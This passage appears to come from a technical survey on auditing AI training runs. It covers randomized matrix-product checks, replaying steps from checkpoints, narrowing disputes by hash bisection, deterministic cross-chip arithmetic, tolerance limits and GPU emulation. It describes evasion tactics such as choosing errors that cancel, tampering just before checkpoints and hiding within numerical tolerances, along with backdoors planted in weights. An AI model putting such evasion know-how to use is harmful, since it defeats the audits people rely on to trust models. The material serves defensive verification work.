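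An attacker who knows $r$ in advance can also choose errors that cancel. For $r = (1, 1)$, changing the second row of the correct product from $(43, 50)$ to $(44, 49)$ leaves its total at 93, so the check passes. The checker should therefore pick $r$ only after the chip has returned $C$ and make the comparison on hardware the attacker doesn't control.

Ordinary checksums, which are meant to catch accidental errors, lack this protection because they use a fixed rule, such as adding up every row. TrainSDC, by Xia and colleagues, cites ATTNChecker, which uses checksums to find and correct extreme errors in attention. TrainSDC's own fingerprints combine all the values in a block with XOR, so two identical changes can cancel out. A second fingerprint also mixes in each value's position, which makes accidental cancellation less likely. But neither fingerprint contains a secret, so an attacker who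 knew the formulas could look for changes that leave both fingerprints the same.

Even a perfect product check wouldn't cover the optimizer, the order of the training data or a weight that changed in memory before the multiplication. To check those, an auditor has to repeat whole training steps.

### Replaying a step

To replay a step, the auditor restores the run's state from just before that step, gives the program the same data and compares the new state with the recorded one. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit of this kind for fine-tuning by an outside company, and points out that saved weights alone aren't enough.

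| What the operator has to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights, Adam's running averages, the step number and the position in the learning-rate schedule | All of them affect the next update |
| Training data and its order | Different examples give different gradients |
| State of the random-number generators | Some training methods switch off random neurons at each step |
| Software versions, number formats and type of chip | They affect rounding and the order of addition |
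| A hash of the result of each step | It stops the operator from changing the record later |

Reusing a random seed may not be enough to repeat a training run's random choices. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that PyTorch's generator gave different numbers for long inputs even with the same seed, so they wrote a replacement. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, calculate each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides the work. They also keep the training text in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. One machine can then replay a step that a cluster carried out.

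The operator has to hand over the hashes before the auditor chooses which steps to replay, because an attacker who knew the choice could avoid tampering with those steps. ReplayAudit's full design chooses the steps using random numbers that a public source publishes at regular intervals, but the version its designers tested generated the numbers locally.

Saving the complete state at every step would take too much storage, so the auditor usually starts from the nearest earlier checkpoint. If the operator saves one every 100 steps, checking step 250 means restoring step 200 and replaying 50 steps.

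Replay can expose bit flips in stored weights, like those in Cai and colleagues' DeepVenom attack. If a weight changes after the operator records one step and before the next begins, the next recorded result will not follow from the previous one.

Exact replay already works for fine-tuning at moderate scale. In separate tests, ReplayAudit reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. These tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

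### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the operator and the auditor both complete a run and get different weights, at least one of them has made a mistake, and an outsider can't tell which from the weights alone. Srivastava and colleagues search for the point where the two runs diverged. Both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which each higher hash covers the two below it. If corresponding hashes in the two trees match, everything beneath them matches too, so each comparison halves the part of the run in dispute, and a search through a million checkpoints takes about 20 comparisons.

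This search makes an "optimistic" system possible, in which the customer accepts a result unless somebody challenges it. If somebody does, the judge only has to repeat the short stretch of training where the two sides first differ.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, narrow the dispute further, to a single operation. The two sides first compare $N$ checkpoints spread across the run. They repeat the stretch between the last checkpoint that matches and the next one, record another $N$ checkpoints within it and continue until only one step is left. Each side repeats at most this fraction of the run:

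$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{1}{N^3}+\cdots=\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

With $N = 20$, that is 5.3%. With $N = 100$, it falls to 1%, but storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. Storing Adam's running averages as well would triple the storage needed.

Both sides list the hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. The judge finds the first operation where the two lists differ. If the inputs match and the outputs don't, the judge repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

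The method gives the right answer if at least one side has done the computation correctly. If both have made the same mistake, their hashes match and no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues therefore want the two sides to be unlikely to share faults, as they might if they used the same data centre. The method also requires two correct machines to produce exactly the same bits, which different types of GPU normally don't.

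### Getting identical results from different chips

Srivastava and colleagues solved this problem for small models by recording how the original chip rounded its results. They trained in 64-bit precision and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the differences between GPUs. Differences can remain when a value is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near a boundary, and the auditor copies it when necessary.

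This method gave identical weights across three types of Nvidia GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), none of which is a leading training chip. The researchers trained an image model from scratch (ResNet-50, with 23 million weights) and fine-tuned a language model (GPT-2, with 117 million). They report that training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per step after compression, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions at each step. Each step covered 512 tokens, so a run over a trillion tokens would need about 39,000 terabytes at the same rate, even for this small model. The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose among $2^n$ versions of the model if $n$ values are close enough to a boundary to be rounded either way. Srivastava and colleagues think this is too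 little control to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

Verde avoids the log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. Its RepOps library calculates different entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms within each entry one at a time. This slowed the training of a Llama model with about 1 billion weights by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on a T4, an older and smaller GPU. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on an A100 slowed by 126%. Both the RepOps runs and the baseline runs used 32-bit arithmetic. Most large runs use 16-bit or 8-bit formats on tensor cores, so switching such a run to this version of RepOps would probably slow it much more.

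The 2025 version worked on only one GPU at a time. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company behind both projects, extended it to clusters and pretrained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Besides fixing the order of operations, they had to make all chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs already do. They also stopped compilers from combining a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. They published the training data and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and expect the same bits, and volunteers can divide the steps among themselves.

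OPEN-1B is the strongest evidence that exact replay across different hardware can work for a whole pretraining run, but the largest models have hundreds of times as many weights.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a second run. The operator would prove that the calculation was correct, and the customer could check the proof quickly. However, Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needs 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a small version of the image model VGG-11. Their own method takes six seconds on the full-sized model.

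### Accepting small differences

An auditor can instead accept small differences between chips' results. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saved checkpoints, and the verifier repeated the parts of training with the largest weight changes and accepted results that were close enough to the saved ones. Later researchers forged records that passed without honest training, partly because the verifier had to tolerate ordinary numerical differences.

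TAO, by Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, sets a separate tolerance for every operation. It combines two kinds of limit. One comes from the mathematics of rounding. When a chip adds $n$ numbers in FP32, the error is at most about

$$(n-1)\times 2^{-24}\times\sum_i |x_i|.$$

For 4,096 numbers, this limit is 0.024% of the sum of their magnitudes. If rounding errors are independent, a limit about 16 times smaller holds with at least 99.93% probability.

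Real differences are smaller still, so TAO also uses limits based on measurements. These come from running each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU, recording the largest differences for each operation and multiplying them by three. For language models, the observed differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

Yao and colleagues then tried to change a model's answer by adding small errors to many operations while staying within the limits. With the measured limits, none of the attacks succeeded, even when those limits were made three times looser. On the language model Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded with the statistical limits and up to 12.6% with the worst-case limits. The measured limits caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. Normal use was 0.3% slower, and settling a dispute required the challenger to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the arithmetic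 of one forward pass.

All of these experiments used FP32 inference. Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by first finding the disputed step, but haven't tested this. They found that errors didn't build up across a model's layers in a single pass. In training, small changes in one direction could still add up over many steps, because TAO limits each operation separately.

Their attacker also couldn't alter the weights. If an attacker supplies a model with a built-in near-tie, as Möller and colleagues did, no tolerance can separate the attack from a harmless difference between chips.

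### When the second chip repeats the error

An auditor who runs the replay on a second chip of the same model can compare the results exactly, but if every chip of that model has the same trojan, the second chip may repeat the malicious error. A chip of a different model probably won't have the trojan, but it rounds differently, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatch, which might hide the attack.

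An exact software copy of the original chip's arithmetic could avoid both problems. The table assumes that the auditor checks the affected calculation.

| Cause of the wrong result | Same model of chip, exact match | Different model, with a tolerance | Exact emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip or voltage glitch | Detected | Detected if large enough | Detected |
| Defect in one chip | Detected if the defective chip doesn't do the replay | Detected if large enough | Detected |
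| Trojan in every chip of one model | Possibly repeated | Detected if large enough | Detected unless the emulator copies the error |
| Backdoor already in the starting weights | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Hawkeye, which Badash and colleagues presented in 2026, emulates Nvidia's tensor cores on an ordinary processor. They worked out the rounding rules by giving the chips carefully chosen numbers. In one test, they had the chip add 1, −1 and a tiny third number, which they kept halving until it disappeared from the answer. On the A100, the smallest number that still appeared was $2^{-24}$. Other tests showed that the A100 adds eight products to its running total and then the next eight, while the H100 adds all 16 together and keeps one more bit. Both chips cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

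These rules don't fit the paper's example of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. Next to a number as large as 65,504, the A100 should drop anything smaller than $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002, so both small terms should disappear and the answer should be 0. The paper gives 0.0020 for the A100. It also describes the L40S as working the same way as the A100, yet reports different answers from the two. The example may have used a different kernel, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

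The main tests support the rules. The emulator matched real GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The paper also claims complete success with 4,096 × 4,096 products, though its results section gives details only for the small ones. The large products matter because a GPU builds them from many small ones, and the result depends on how the kernel divides and recombines the work. An emulator has to copy the order of those steps as well as the rounding.

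Hawkeye is slow. It took between 41 and 53 seconds to emulate one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At roughly six operations per weight per token, a training step with an 8-billion-weight model and a million tokens needs as much arithmetic as 350,000 of these products. Emulating that step would take one such processor about 195 days. Badash and colleagues expect a GPU version to be faster.

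Emulation is much more practical after a search has narrowed a dispute to one product. An auditor could also check randomly chosen products if the operator had recorded their inputs and outputs. At 48 seconds each, checking 1,000 large products would take about 13 hours.

This could expose a trojan present in every chip of one model. Random test products would rarely include the trigger, so the emulator's rules would probably describe the chip's normal arithmetic even if the researchers had derived them from altered chips. But a flaw that is always active would become part of the rules.

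Nobody has yet used Hawkeye to check a complete model, let alone a training run. It covers the three generations of Nvidia GPUs that include the A100, L40S and H100, but not the newer Blackwell chips. It needs further work to cover attention, convolution and calculations spread over many GPUs.

RepOps also avoids the dilemma if the operator adopts it before training. An auditor could then replay a step from an Nvidia cluster on an Apple GPU and still require an exact match. To pass the check, an attacker would have to produce the same error on both companies' hardware.

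### How many steps to check

All these methods can miss an attack if the auditor checks only a few steps. Suppose an attacker tampers with 10 steps in a run of a million, and the auditor checks 1,000 chosen at random. By the same formula as for inspecting chips, the chance of catching the attack is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 1\%.$$

The auditor has to replay a large part of the run to catch such a rare attack reliably.

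| Share of steps checked | Chance of including at least one of the 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 26% | 95% |

The auditor has to start each replay from a saved checkpoint, so if the operator saves one every 100 steps, checking 1,000 scattered steps means replaying about 50,000. The replay also exposes any tampered step it passes through, which raises the chance of detection to about 40% if the attacker chose the steps at random. An attacker who knew the schedule could reduce the chance to 1% by tampering only with the last step before a checkpoint. The auditor can prevent this by continuing every replay to the next checkpoint.

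A hardware attack may need even fewer steps. One of DeepVenom's attacks flipped bits in three rounds. If each round fell within a single step, an auditor who checked 10% of the run would have only a 27% chance of checking at least one of those steps.

ReplayAudit tries to improve these odds by checking more of the suspicious steps, which are those with unusual changes in the loss or unusually large or small weight updates. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the suspicious group contained nine of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only one of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the suspicious group contained none of the skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random sampling. These comparisons also used a sample size that depended on where the tampering was, which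 a real auditor wouldn't know.

Guided sampling therefore helps most against crude tampering. The faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied changed the weights while the loss stayed close to normal. If an attacker produced similar errors, the auditor would have little reason to check one training step rather than another.
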